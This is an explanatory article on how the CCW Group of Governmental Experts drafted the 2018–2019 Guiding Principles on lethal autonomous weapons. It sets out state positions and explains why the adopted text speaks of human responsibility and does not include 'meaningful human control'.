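# The 2019 Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons: How They Were Negotiated and Why They Omit "Meaningful Human Control"

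## The weapons convention, its expert group and the rule of consensus

The Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems are eleven statements about weapons that, broadly, select and attack targets without further human action. Government experts meeting in Geneva agreed on ten of them in 2018 and the eleventh in 2019, and the states that had set up the expert group endorsed the full list late that year. The principles are not legally binding, but they affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. They also address hacking, terrorism and civilian research. Most participating states wanted the text to require human control over the weapons. It does not, in good part because of the treaty under which the experts met and the way its members make decisions.

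### A treaty made to be extended

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and deals with weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main text does not ban particular weapons. Those bans are in separate protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. By July 2023, 126 states, known as the High Contracting Parties, had joined the convention.

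Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) sets out how to add a protocol. Any party may propose one for a category of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. If a majority of the parties (at least eighteen) agrees, the UN Secretary-General calls a conference and invites all states. The conference may adopt the protocol, which takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it.

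A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins the convention, and the rest are optional. Under Article 8, the conference has to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". In practice, the parties have taken that to mean by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state formally objects. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore block it for every other state, even though it could stay out of the protocol itself.

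The results have been mixed. In 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. The parties could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions, so supporters of those bans negotiated separate treaties outside the convention, as Elvira Rosert recounts in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg.

### The terms in dispute

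The experts had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system in 2019, in large part because autonomy was hard to pin down. In the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), delegations described autonomy as a spectrum and noted that it can vary between functions of the same weapon. A drone may fly itself home and still wait for a person to pick every target. A close-in defence gun on a warship does far less, but it can open fire on an incoming missile by itself, within parameters its crew set beforehand. Delegations debated whether such guns belonged to their subject at all. Because a machine with modest autonomy overall can still be highly autonomous in selecting and attacking targets, much of the argument focused on these two *critical functions*.

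International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. Applying these rules takes judgement about the circumstances of each attack, and the dispute about autonomous weapons starts from that need for judgement.

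Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances, a process called a *weapons review*. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the CCW parties restated this duty and declared that they would urge states without such reviews to start them.

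*Meaningful human control* is a proposed standard under which people must keep real, not just nominal, control over the use of force, usually over the critical functions. Someone who has two seconds to press "approve" is involved in the attack, but few advocates would say they control it. The phrase came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the weapons-review provision, which began urging it on governments in 2013. According to *Report on Activities* by Wareham (2017), the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Heather Roff of Arizona State University had written delegates an eight-page memo on the idea by the end of 2016, from a project with Richard Moyes of Article 36.

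### From informal talks to a mandate

Angela Kane, the UN's former High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalls in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that states could have taken up the subject in the General Assembly, which decides by majority, instead of the CCW. The CCW had the advantage of allowing new protocols. It also decided by consensus, which Kane thinks mattered to governments because any one of them could block a mandate or a decision.

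The parties began cautiously in 2013 by asking their Chair to hold four days of informal talks the following May and to report on them "under his own responsibility", according to the mandate reproduced in UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Such a report commits no state, so the parties did not have to agree on it. Human control came up at this first meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* describes it as the main point of common ground, but the group advocates disarmament, and few governments had a policy at the time.

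A second informal meeting followed in April 2015 and a third, which 94 states attended, in April 2016. The experts at the third meeting had the added power to agree by consensus on recommendations for further work, and UNODA records that they used it to propose a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

That proposal went to the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016. By Wareham's account, every state that spoke about it supported it except Russia. When the conference president put the decision to the delegations, Russia called a formal group premature, but said that it does not traditionally block arms-control talks that leave its military defence capacity intact and that it would not object. The president then gavelled the decision through. A decision can therefore pass by consensus in the CCW despite considerable disapproval, as long as no state formally objects.

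The group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" for dealing with the technology, in the wording that Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives for a later renewal of the mandate. The group was not instructed to negotiate a treaty, but its mandate did not exclude one, and campaigners pointed out that earlier expert groups had led to new protocols, including the laser ban.

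"Open-ended" describes the group's membership, not its duration. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that all CCW parties may take part, along with observer states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. Non-governmental organisations can attend public meetings and speak when the presiding officer invites them, but they have no say in the decision. The session planned for early 2017 did not take place because several parties had not paid their dues. The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, with Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as Chair.

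### How a text gets through

The Chair writes the first draft of the group's report, drawing on the week's discussion and the working papers that states have submitted. Delegations respond from the floor by asking for deletions, proposing other wording, or objecting to one another's proposals. The Chair revises the draft and brings it back, more than once if necessary, and the group adopts the report once no delegation objects. The report then goes to the annual meeting of the High Contracting Parties, who decide what to do with it and set the group's mandate for the following year.

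In 2017 the sequence took little more than a week. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a first draft dated 16 November, and a second draft and the final conclusions dated 17 November. The parties met the following week. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that they "noted" the group's report as a whole and "welcomed" its conclusions and recommendations. Diplomats choose these verbs carefully, because only "welcomed" implies approval. The parties also gave the group ten days of meetings in 2018.

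The Chair also writes a summary of the discussion, which does not go through this process. It is annexed to the report under the Chair's sole responsibility, so a delegation cannot have a line removed by objecting to it. In his summary of the 2018 sessions, Gill wrote that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept" for advancing the discussions. In the part of the report that the states adopted, the phrase "human control" appears only in descriptions of what some of them had proposed. A quotation about human control from "the 2018 report" may therefore come from the Chair's summary rather than from text the states adopted.

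The legal basis for consensus is weaker than the delegates' adherence to it suggests. Rosert, in the IFSH brief, calls it more a tradition than an explicit requirement. The rules of procedure only refer decisions back to Article 8 of the convention, which refers back to the way states adopted the convention itself. They adopted it without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that this failure to agree had created no rule for the future and that the parties were free to choose another procedure. The rules also provide for votes on some procedural matters, as Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out. However, when the parties renewed the expert group's mandate in 2017, they explicitly required consensus, writing that the group "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

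Suppose eighty delegations want the words "human control" in a paragraph and one does not. The eighty would win a vote in the General Assembly. In the expert group, they can drop the words, look for vaguer ones that the objector will accept, or insist and lose the report, along with its recommendation for next year's mandate. An objector that is content with existing law has much less to lose, because failure leaves that law unchanged. Wareham quotes a CCW saying that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so a state that cares about one clause can also withhold its assent from all the others until it gets what it wants.

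In November 2017, the consensus rule kept a new item off the agenda of the parties' own meeting. The Chair had consulted on the item, which concerned conventional weapons and their effects on civilians, particularly where civilians are concentrated, and had put it into a revised agenda. There was no consensus on the revision, so the meeting used the earlier agenda, and eighteen states discussed the topic under "Other matters". The rule had a harsher effect at the 2021 Review Conference. According to the campaigner Acheson, in *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, Russian delegates repeated that their position had not changed while passage after passage was removed from the final document.

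Bargaining by consensus favours broad terms, since states that disagree can each read their own policy into them. It also favours language that everyone has accepted before, because a delegation that objects to it has to explain what has changed. For example, the parties restated the sentence on weapons reviews in 2016, and it reappeared almost unchanged two years later as one of the guiding principles.

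Still, states have reasons to avoid using a veto. Russia's 2016 statement suggests that it did not want to be seen using one. And if supporters of a ban give up on the CCW, they can negotiate their own treaty elsewhere, as they did on mines and cluster munitions. It is hard to judge how much this worries their opponents. Such a treaty would not bind a state that refused to join, but Kane expected the states against negotiations to resist any move to the General Assembly, because they would lose control of the issue there.

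Campaigners object to the power the consensus rule gives a single country, for example in Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). Rosert wants to replace the rule with a two-thirds majority, but grants that states are more likely to comply with norms they have all accepted.

### What the group agreed in 2017

Acheson (2017), an advocate of a legally binding instrument who attended the first session, reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that most states there regarded such an instrument as the best option. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a ban. France and Germany suggested a non-binding political declaration instead. All the states could accept another ten days of meetings and a short list of conclusions.

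Three of these conclusions closely resemble later principles. The group agreed that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including the potential development and use of lethal autonomous ones. In 2018 the experts made this their first principle, almost unchanged. The group also agreed that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict and must ensure accountability for lethal action by the weapons their forces use. Because the same technology has civilian uses, they agreed that their work should not hamper progress in civilian research and development, or access to it. This also became a principle, with "peaceful uses" replacing the reference to research.

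Governments gave up little by agreeing to this. None of them was arguing that autonomous weapons lay outside the law, and a state can accept responsibility for its weapons without accepting any limit on how they work. The conclusion on responsibility also concerns states, not the person who launches an attack. The group agreed only to keep discussing that person's role. It concluded that the "human element" in the use of lethal force needed further consideration, and that the experts should further assess "human-machine interaction" in the development, deployment and use of the weapons. Both phrases went onto the agenda for 2018.

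## How ten principles were drafted in August 2018

The expert group discussed the "human element" and "human-machine interaction" at two sessions in 2018, from 9 to 13 April and from 27 to 31 August. At the April session, a recommendation to negotiate a treaty already looked unlikely. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), the coalition that Wareham coordinates, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move towards new law. About two dozen states, most of them European, saw no need for it yet.

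Gill, who chaired both sessions, is an engineer by training and had been India's disarmament ambassador. In The Verge's *Inside the United Nations' effort to regulate autonomous killer robots*, an interview from shortly before the August session, he said that as Chair he had no view on which option states should choose. He hoped to end the week with a report that captured "some building blocks". He thought delegations broadly agreed that human accountability for the use of force was indispensable, and that the open question was what quality of human-machine interface this required. The principles ended up close to that position.

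### The sunrise slide and the grid of terms

In April Gill showed delegations a chart, which became known as the "sunrise" slide, of the points at which people deal with a weapon. It had four stages: research and development; testing, evaluation and certification; deployment, with command and control; and use, including the option to abort. Some delegations wanted to extend it at both ends. *Human control for human rights* (Acheson 2018) reported that the British paper for August added "national policies" at the start and damage assessment and lessons learned at the end. The final version runs from stage 0, political direction before development, to stage 5, assessment after use.

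The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), which covers the April session, describes what human control means at each stage. During development, it means that engineers build in the instruments an operator needs to intervene. At deployment, people decide when and where to use force, and they keep a communication link to the weapon, even if it is intermittent. During use, the operator has to understand the situation and be able to override the machine, at least while it selects and engages a target. Afterwards, someone has to be able to establish who is accountable, which may require records of what the weapon did.

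The slide also had bands for national regulation, international regulation and industry standards. National rules could cover every stage, but Gill noted that international and industry rules might reach only some of them. He similarly told The Verge that trying to govern the technology by treaty alone, ignoring national and industry rules, would have little chance of success.

An anti-tank artillery shell that delegations discussed in August shows how much the choice of stage matters. The shell carries two submunitions, each of which scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. The crew chooses the target area but can do nothing more once the submunitions are released. The shell had been in service for fifteen years and had passed weapons reviews in two states. Humans have very little control over this weapon at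 the last stage, but a good deal across all the stages on the slide, because they design, test and review it and decide where to fire it.

Some delegations answered that spreading control over many stages did not dilute responsibility, because accountability applied at every stage. That may be right, but it does not settle how much control people must have at the moment of attack, which was the main concern of supporters of meaningful human control.

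Gill also used a grid of words that delegations had used to describe the human role. One column had four verbs: maintaining, ensuring, exerting and preserving. The next had six qualifiers, among them "meaningful", "appropriate", "sufficient" and "minimum level of". The last column, which followed the fixed word "human", had eight nouns: participation, involvement, responsibility, supervision, validation, control, judgment and decision. Taking one entry from each column gives 192 possible phrases, including "maintaining meaningful human control" and "exerting appropriate human judgment". The latter is close to the wording the United States preferred.

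The grid reflected a real disagreement. In *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen found what seemed a clear consensus in 2018 that people should retain control over the weapons they use. States could not agree on the type or degree of control, or on whether existing law already required it. The grid reappeared unchanged in August. Listing eight nouns side by side also made it easier to settle on one that nobody opposed.

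### Four drafts in four days

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists drafts of the conclusions dated 29, 30 and 31 August and a last version dated 1 September. Comparing participants' reports of the debate with the adopted text gives a fair idea of what changed between versions. The fullest reports are by Acheson, a campaigner for a treaty.

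Delegations spent Thursday, 30 August, on the draft. Some proposed so many changes that they "essentially rewrote the document", according to *Effectuating our intention* (Acheson, 2018). Gill had also introduced terms that delegations had to work out before they could object to them. The draft referred to "human agency", though the discussion until then had been about human control. It also proposed a "technology lighthouse mechanism", which, by Acheson's account, no delegation understood.

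"Human agency" does not appear in the final report. The "lighthouse" remains only in the Chair's annexed summary, as a "lighthouse function" of keeping watch on new technology under the political declaration that France and Germany wanted. Acheson also counts "intelligent autonomous systems" among the new terms, but the group had already used it in its 2017 conclusion on civilian research, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*. The term became "intelligent autonomous technologies" in the principle on peaceful uses.

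Delegations also disagreed about how to organise the text. Surber, an ICT4Peace Foundation adviser who reported on the session, writes in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* (2018) that someone proposed merging the chapters on characterising the weapons and on the human element. Many states considered the two together because they defined autonomous weapons by the degree of human control. The group rejected the merger, which would have made it harder to discuss what these weapons are without also discussing how much control people have over them.

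Germany objected to any wording that seemed to assume autonomous weapons would one day be in operation, and states also disagreed over whether to call the weapons and their problems "potential". The adopted text includes "potential challenges" in its opening paragraph and "potential development and use" in the first principle, a phrase states had already accepted in 2017.

On Friday many delegates realised that they were negotiating principles. Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, writes that few seemed to have expected this, since nobody had agreed beforehand that the session would produce any. Regional consultations on 17 August had apparently not prepared them for it. The idea was familiar, because the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, had submitted a paper on "general principles" in April, and the Franco-German declaration was supposed to set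 out principles too. Those were proposals by particular states, whereas governments might later cite a list in the group's own report to limit what the group could discuss. Delegations now had a few hours to decide what they could accept.

They finished at about a quarter past one on Saturday morning, after eight extra hours by Surber's count. The text was "much slimmer" than the first draft, according to Boulanin and colleagues. These are the ten principles, with their closest antecedents in the earlier discussions:

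| 2018 letter | Letter since 2019 | Subject | Closest antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons systems | 2017 conclusion |
| (b) | (b) | Human responsibility for decisions on using weapons | Chair's slide and grid |
| (c) | (d) | Accountability, including through a chain of human command and control | 2017 conclusion on accountability |
| (d) | (e) | Weapons reviews | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I; 2016 declaration |
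| (e) | (f) | Safeguards against hacking, terrorists and proliferation | States' lists of security risks |
| (f) | (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation | Debate on testing and certification |
| (g) | (h) | Using the technology to uphold IHL | Dispute over benefits |
| (h) | (i) | No anthropomorphizing of the technology | Debate on characterisation |
| (i) | (j) | No obstacle to peaceful uses | 2017 conclusion |
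| (j) | (k) | The CCW as an appropriate framework | Debate on policy options |

Two days later, *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018), a press release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, included the ten among "more than 20 non-binding principles and recommendations" rather than presenting them as a separate achievement. The figure makes sense if it also includes the fourteen lettered points in the next two chapters.

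### Human rights law and ethics

International human rights law covers policing and border control as well as war, so a text that referred to it would have covered uses of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. According to Acheson, the United States and Russia argued that this law did not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons. Acheson saw this as a retreat from 2016, when there was widespread agreement that it did.

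Other accounts report the same objection but do not confirm it independently. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* attributes it to the director of Reaching Critical Will, and *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems: Recent Developments*, an article by Evans and Salmanowitz (2019) for the legal site Lawfare, essentially does the same. The adopted text is at least consistent with the reported objection.

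Costa Rica, Panama, China and Cuba resisted deleting the explicit mention of human rights law. Some proposals kept it, and others would have replaced it with the UN Charter. The group adopted China's suggestion, and in the opening paragraph states affirmed that international law, "in particular the United Nations Charter" and IHL, should guide the group's work. The general term "international law" still covers human rights law, but a state that wants to rely on it has to argue that it applies. The UN report mentions human rights law by name only once, in the annexed summary, where it appears in a remark by a visiting engineer, Anthony Gillespie.

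Efforts to include ethics were more successful. Austria and Costa Rica insisted on mentioning it, and the same paragraph refers to "relevant ethical perspectives". On Thursday, delegations also argued over which kinds of expertise to recognise. A few wanted only military and technical expertise, while Austria and others insisted on including legal and ethical knowledge. The final text encourages "cross-disciplinary experts" to attend and calls for ethics reviews during research "where feasible and appropriate".

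### How "benefits" became principle (h)

In April, the United States had submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons technology, arguing that automated targeting could make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians. The draft before delegations on 30 August suggested that autonomous weapons might help promote or uphold compliance with international law. According to Acheson, Australia asked Gill to elaborate on the benefits, while several other governments wanted to delete every reference to them.

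By the last night, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico were refusing any set of principles that mentioned benefits. Evans and Salmanowitz describe a somewhat softer position, in which delegations objected to mentioning benefits without explaining the accompanying risks. The two accounts are compatible, since different delegations may have wanted different things. Either way, there was no consensus for including the word.

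Under the adopted principle (g), now (h), states should consider using the technology "in upholding compliance with IHL and other applicable international legal obligations". A government can accept that this possibility deserves consideration without agreeing that autonomous weapons would make any attack more lawful. The principle leaves out the word the United States and Australia wanted but keeps the idea behind it.

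The conclusions that states adopted do not mention benefits anywhere else. In the annexed summary, Gill recorded that several delegations wanted to assess "possible humanitarian and military benefits" further, and that two of the invited experts had also spoken of benefits. The adopted conclusions include a separate paragraph on risks, which lists arms races, a lower threshold for using force, hacking and terrorism, but only as concerns that delegations had raised.

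In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes also attributes the principle mainly to the United States and calls it primarily a political counter to the view that the technology has only bad implications. In his reading, states chose the verb "upholding" because it implies that their forces already comply with the law, and states do not admit to having a problem with compliance.

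### Human control in the annex, responsibility in the principles

Gill wrote two summaries in 2018, one after April and one for the final report, and the later one supports human control more strongly. In the first, he recorded the point that terms such as human control "did not create an obligation under IHL". In the second, he wrote that IHL does not "expressly" foresee these terms, which leaves more room to argue that it implies them. He added that many delegations considered human control, particularly over the critical functions, necessary for compliance with IHL, while some saw difficulties with the notion. His line about human control as a "core concept" is also new.

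No delegation could veto these sentences, because the summary was his own. Any delegation could veto wording in the principles, where states affirmed that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". They chose "responsibility" from the eight nouns in the grid and attached none of the six qualifiers. They also wrote that this should be considered "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system", which is the idea shown in the sunrise slide. The word "control" appears in the principle on accountability, but only in the military expression "human command and control".

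The adopted text comes closest to requiring control in its chapter on the human element. The chapter repeats that states must retain human responsibility for the use of force, and adds that this "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon". The intervention has to be possible or feasible and necessary for compliance with IHL, and even then responsibility only "could" extend to it. In Gill's summary, by contrast, delegations say that the operator "must maintain the capacity to intervene".

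In his April summary, Gill wrote that a weapons system "must possess the capability of distinction and proportionality", as if the machine itself applied the law. Under the later version, states must show that people can use the weapon in accordance with those rules. The principle against anthropomorphizing asks states to avoid treating machines as if they were people when they make policy. It also suited Gill, who had told The Verge that images of Terminators did not help an advanced conversation.

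### Why the principles were only "possible"

The ten principles appear under the heading "Possible Guiding Principles", even though the sentence beneath it records that states "affirmed" them, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". In diplomatic usage, this phrase means that a state can accept the text now and still argue for something different later. Delegations that had learned of the principles only that week probably would not have agreed to them without the label "Possible". It allowed supporters of a treaty to accept a list that omitted human control and keep pressing for it, and it assured opponents that they had not taken a first step towards a treaty.

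The principles were also meant to guide the group's own work. In his summary, Gill called them an "early harvest" that states could update as the work progressed, and suggested they might help people dealing with autonomous systems outside the CCW. On 3 September the UN issued a press release headed *Secretary-General welcomes consensus on possible guiding principles* (2018), but the principles' 2019 title no longer included the word "possible".

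States agreed much less about what to do next. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". Germany suggested a smaller change, that the group focus on options for an "Outcome Document". On Thursday evening Acheson still thought a slightly stronger mandate might survive. On Friday night Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed anything beyond further discussion, so the group recommended keeping its existing mandate for another year. Both proposals went into the annex.

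Those five differ slightly from the five that had rejected new law in April. France had supported the political declaration, and the United Kingdom, though against a negotiating mandate, was less vocal about it. Campaigners say that a majority wanted treaty negotiations. Boulanin and colleagues count 28 states that had individually backed a binding instrument by the end of the year. By the campaign's count, 88 states took part in August. The claim of a majority therefore depends largely on counting the members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which had asked as a bloc for a binding instrument.

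### From ten days to seven

The group had recommended ten days of meetings for 2019, the same as in 2018, but even in August not everyone was satisfied with that. The adopted text mentions a suggestion for "rationalizing" the number of days, and the annex gives the suggested number as five.

Gill presented the report to the High Contracting Parties when they met from 21 to 23 November 2018. In *Statement on the Way Forward*, Wareham (2018) thanked him on behalf of the campaign for a "substantive outcome", which was warmer than the campaign's press release in September. The parties approved the report and renewed the mandate, but they could not agree on the length of the meetings. Some states wanted twenty days to move faster, while others pointed to the cost of sending delegations to Geneva. Money was short in general, and at the same meeting the parties turned down proposals for a contingency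 fund and a voluntary reserve.

States agreed to meet for seven days, at Russia's insistence according to Boulanin and colleagues. Those that wanted more time had little leverage, because the group could not meet at all without a mandate agreed by consensus. Evans and Salmanowitz expected only five of the days to go to substantive debate. A new Chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, would have to return to the question of human control in that time.

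## Arguments for and against writing "human control" into the text

In April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) told the expert group that virtually all states wanted people to keep control over the use of force. Most of them called this "human control", and a few spoke of human intervention or judgment instead. That was roughly right, but the agreement resolved little, because governments meant different things by the same phrase and some that opposed a treaty did not object to it.

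### Why the United States preferred "judgment"

The United States already had its own wording. Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), American diplomats called this phrase more useful because people deal with a weapon throughout its development and use, not only when someone decides to engage a target.

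The US delegation made its full case in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the August session. In its view, the important thing is that machines help "effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators, meaning that a weapon does what its users intend. The danger is an "unintended engagement", which is damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. Examples include an accidental strike on civilians or friendly troops, and a strike on an authorised target after the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. The directive therefore requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time the commander intended, or to break off or seek further human input.

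The Americans also argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, approving each strike it recommends by reflex. They added that giving up control can serve a person's intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The paper defends guns such as the Phalanx for the same reason, because they hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

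The example of the reflexive operator is a weaker argument against "meaningful human control" than it might seem, because supporters of the phrase worry about the same person. Human Rights Watch explained that states add words like "meaningful" or "effective" so that control is not illusory. The aircraft is a better example. But a pilot almost always wants to avoid crashing, whereas a commander who wants to destroy a particular truck may change their mind when an ambulance parks beside it. It then matters a good deal whether anyone can still intervene.

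Intention is also an elastic standard. In the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), the delegation described three ways of using autonomy:

- An operator fires at an enemy missile battery, and the weapon's sensors help it home in on that battery.
- Sensors assess a possible target, and a commander weighs the assessment before deciding whether to strike. How far the commander may rely on it depends on how often the system mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other information suggests, and how urgent the decision is.
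- A commander activates a weapon that will select and attack targets nobody knew about at the time, such as incoming rockets.

In the last case the commander intends to hit any object of a certain category that appears within the weapon's reach while the weapon is on. The United States compared this to laying anti-tank mines, which can be lawful even though nobody has a specific tank in mind. The comparison is fair, but mines are among the few weapons that have their own CCW protocol, so a supporter of new rules could also cite the comparison.

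### Whether the law already requires control

American delegates also denied that control was a legal requirement. They argued in 2018 that the CCW and its protocols are meant to ensure that people use weapons in keeping with distinction, proportionality and precautions, not to increase human control. Control can help with this, they said, but it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a US statement from September, says more bluntly that IHL does not establish a requirement for "human control" as such.

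This seems correct as a description of the treaties. Estonia, which was more comfortable with the term, similarly said in March 2019 that the need for control "does not arise from any discrete rule of international law" (quoted in *Convergence*, a compilation of European statements for the Dutch peace organisation PAX; Kayser and Beck, 2019). Estonia regarded control as a practical way to ensure that force is used lawfully. The Netherlands, however, considered fully autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control to be illegal already. The Dutch and American governments thus both thought existing law was adequate, but they disagreed about its content.

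The legal argument does not determine what belongs in a non-binding list of principles. The group adopted a principle against anthropomorphizing machines, although no rule of IHL requires policymakers to avoid doing so.

The United States also objected on practical grounds. It warned that technology moves so fast that new standards might be obsolete soon after states agreed on them, and that a design that would be indiscriminate today might later prove safer for civilians than existing weapons. It wanted states to exchange practices and review their own weapons instead. This is a good argument against fixing a technical limit such as a maximum flight time, but a weaker one against a rule about what people must do. In the UN's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), Gjorgjinski recorded that many delegations wanted to focus on the human element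 partly because that approach was neutral about technology.

### Britain and control over the whole life cycle

Britain did not object to the word "control". In a December 2017 letter, the FCO (2017), then the British foreign ministry, said Britain had consistently held that the group should work on definitions of both autonomous weapons and meaningful human control. The British paper for August 2018 had "human control" in its title. UNA-UK, which wanted a ban, reported that delegates treated the paper as a starting point on the subject, although Britain still maintained that existing law was sufficient.

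In a statement of March 2019, which Kayser and Beck quote at length, British diplomats argued that direct human involvement in every detailed action of a weapon might be neither practical nor desirable, and that looking only at the critical functions would probably not ensure control. They said control came from the "cumulative effect of multiple safeguards" during development and operation. People could limit the kinds of target a machine may attack without further input, how far and how long it may operate away from them, and how many attacks it may make before someone has to intervene, but they would have to review these limits as circumstances changed. Operators also needed to know the system well, and a commander or operator should always be able to explain a lethal effect afterwards.

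This argument has some merit. An operator who has a veto but does not understand the weapon may add very little, and training and design can help with that. But judging safeguards by their combined effect sets no minimum for any one of them, so in principle a great deal of testing could make up for nobody watching the attack.

Critics concentrated on this point. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), a group of academics who want to restrict these weapons, told the August session that neither a weapons review nor good design amounts to human control. Switzerland, which did not share ICRAC's enthusiasm for a treaty, asked in 2019 what level of control people always need when they use a weapon, whatever control its designers have already built in. Article 36, responding to a later British paper in its *Letter to the UK government*, worried that the British approach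 might give too much weight to early research and development.

### What France and Russia opposed

France objected to a treaty, but apparently not to the phrase "human control". The political declaration it proposed with Germany was meant to include the need for human control, according to the United Nations report of the 2018 session. In March 2019 French diplomats called negotiations on a binding instrument or a preventive ban "premature and counterproductive", pointing out that governments were still far apart and that some had not yet formed a position. They thought states could still agree on political commitments, and wanted to base these on the ten principles.

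Later French papers are more specific about control. France (2021) called for people to retain "sufficient human control" over partially autonomous weapons throughout the weapons' life cycle. Humans would define the rules of engagement and each mission's framework, and make the critical decisions on using force. France (2024) distinguished these weapons from fully autonomous ones, which operate completely outside human control and the chain of command.

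That second category is very small. An article in War on the Rocks cites a French committee that defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without human commanders assessing the situation. No such weapon exists yet, so France could firmly oppose full autonomy without giving up anything its forces had.

Russia went further in its opposition. According to UNA-UK, it was one of five states that opposed both a treaty and the French option of a political declaration in August 2018. Russia's submissions mainly concerned definitions and military uses. Reaching Critical Will lists a 2018 Russian proposal for a working definition of "fully-autonomous systems", and its *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a Russian paper on the "potential opportunities and limitations" of using autonomous weapons.

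Gill's 2018 summary contains a definition that is probably Russia's, since it begins with the term Russia used, although Gill did not attribute any of the definitions to states. It covers unmanned devices, "other than ammunition", designed to carry out combat and support tasks "without any participation of an operator". This definition would remove most of the argument about control, because it would exclude shells and missiles as ammunition, along with any weapon whose operator still had any role.

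The same summary records a view that IHL applies fully and needs no "modernization, or adaptation". That would fit Russia's rejection of new law, but several other states could have expressed it. The evidence from 2018 is enough to conclude that Russia opposed new rules of any kind, but not to determine whether it separately objected to the words "human control".

### The case for a rule on control

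The negotiating mandate proposed by Austria, Brazil and Chile was narrower than the British approach because it applied meaningful human control only to the critical functions. It did not define "meaningful". In March 2019, Austria answered criticism of this omission by saying that states could clarify the open points only by negotiating.

Austria also gave legal reasons. It argued that proportionality requires a "distinctively human judgement" and that a machine might be unable to make the assessment in a populated area where the situation changes quickly. Distinction depends on data that may be biased, inaccurate or missing in wartime. People must be able to override the weapon in order to take precautions. Austria did not think that weapons reviews could replace a specific international rule, because each state carries out its own review and, without such a rule, states would probably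 reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

The Non-Aligned Movement's paper, *General Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, addressed the form new rules should take. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that, in the March 2019 discussion of IHL, the movement and other CCW parties again proposed regulating the weapons through binding instruments, in line with that paper. The UN's 2018 report lists an instrument containing "prohibitions and regulations" separately from the mandate on human control. The movement's members therefore count towards a majority for a treaty, but their support for one does not show that they all agreed on human control over the critical functions.

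The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with IHL, made an ethical argument as well as a legal one. In the passages that Kayser and Beck quote, it held that combatants must make context-specific judgements to comply with the law, and that people must keep their agency in decisions to use force, to uphold "moral responsibility and human dignity". In principle, the legal argument could weaken if machines became good enough at telling soldiers from civilians, but the ethical one would still apply to a machine that never hit the wrong person.

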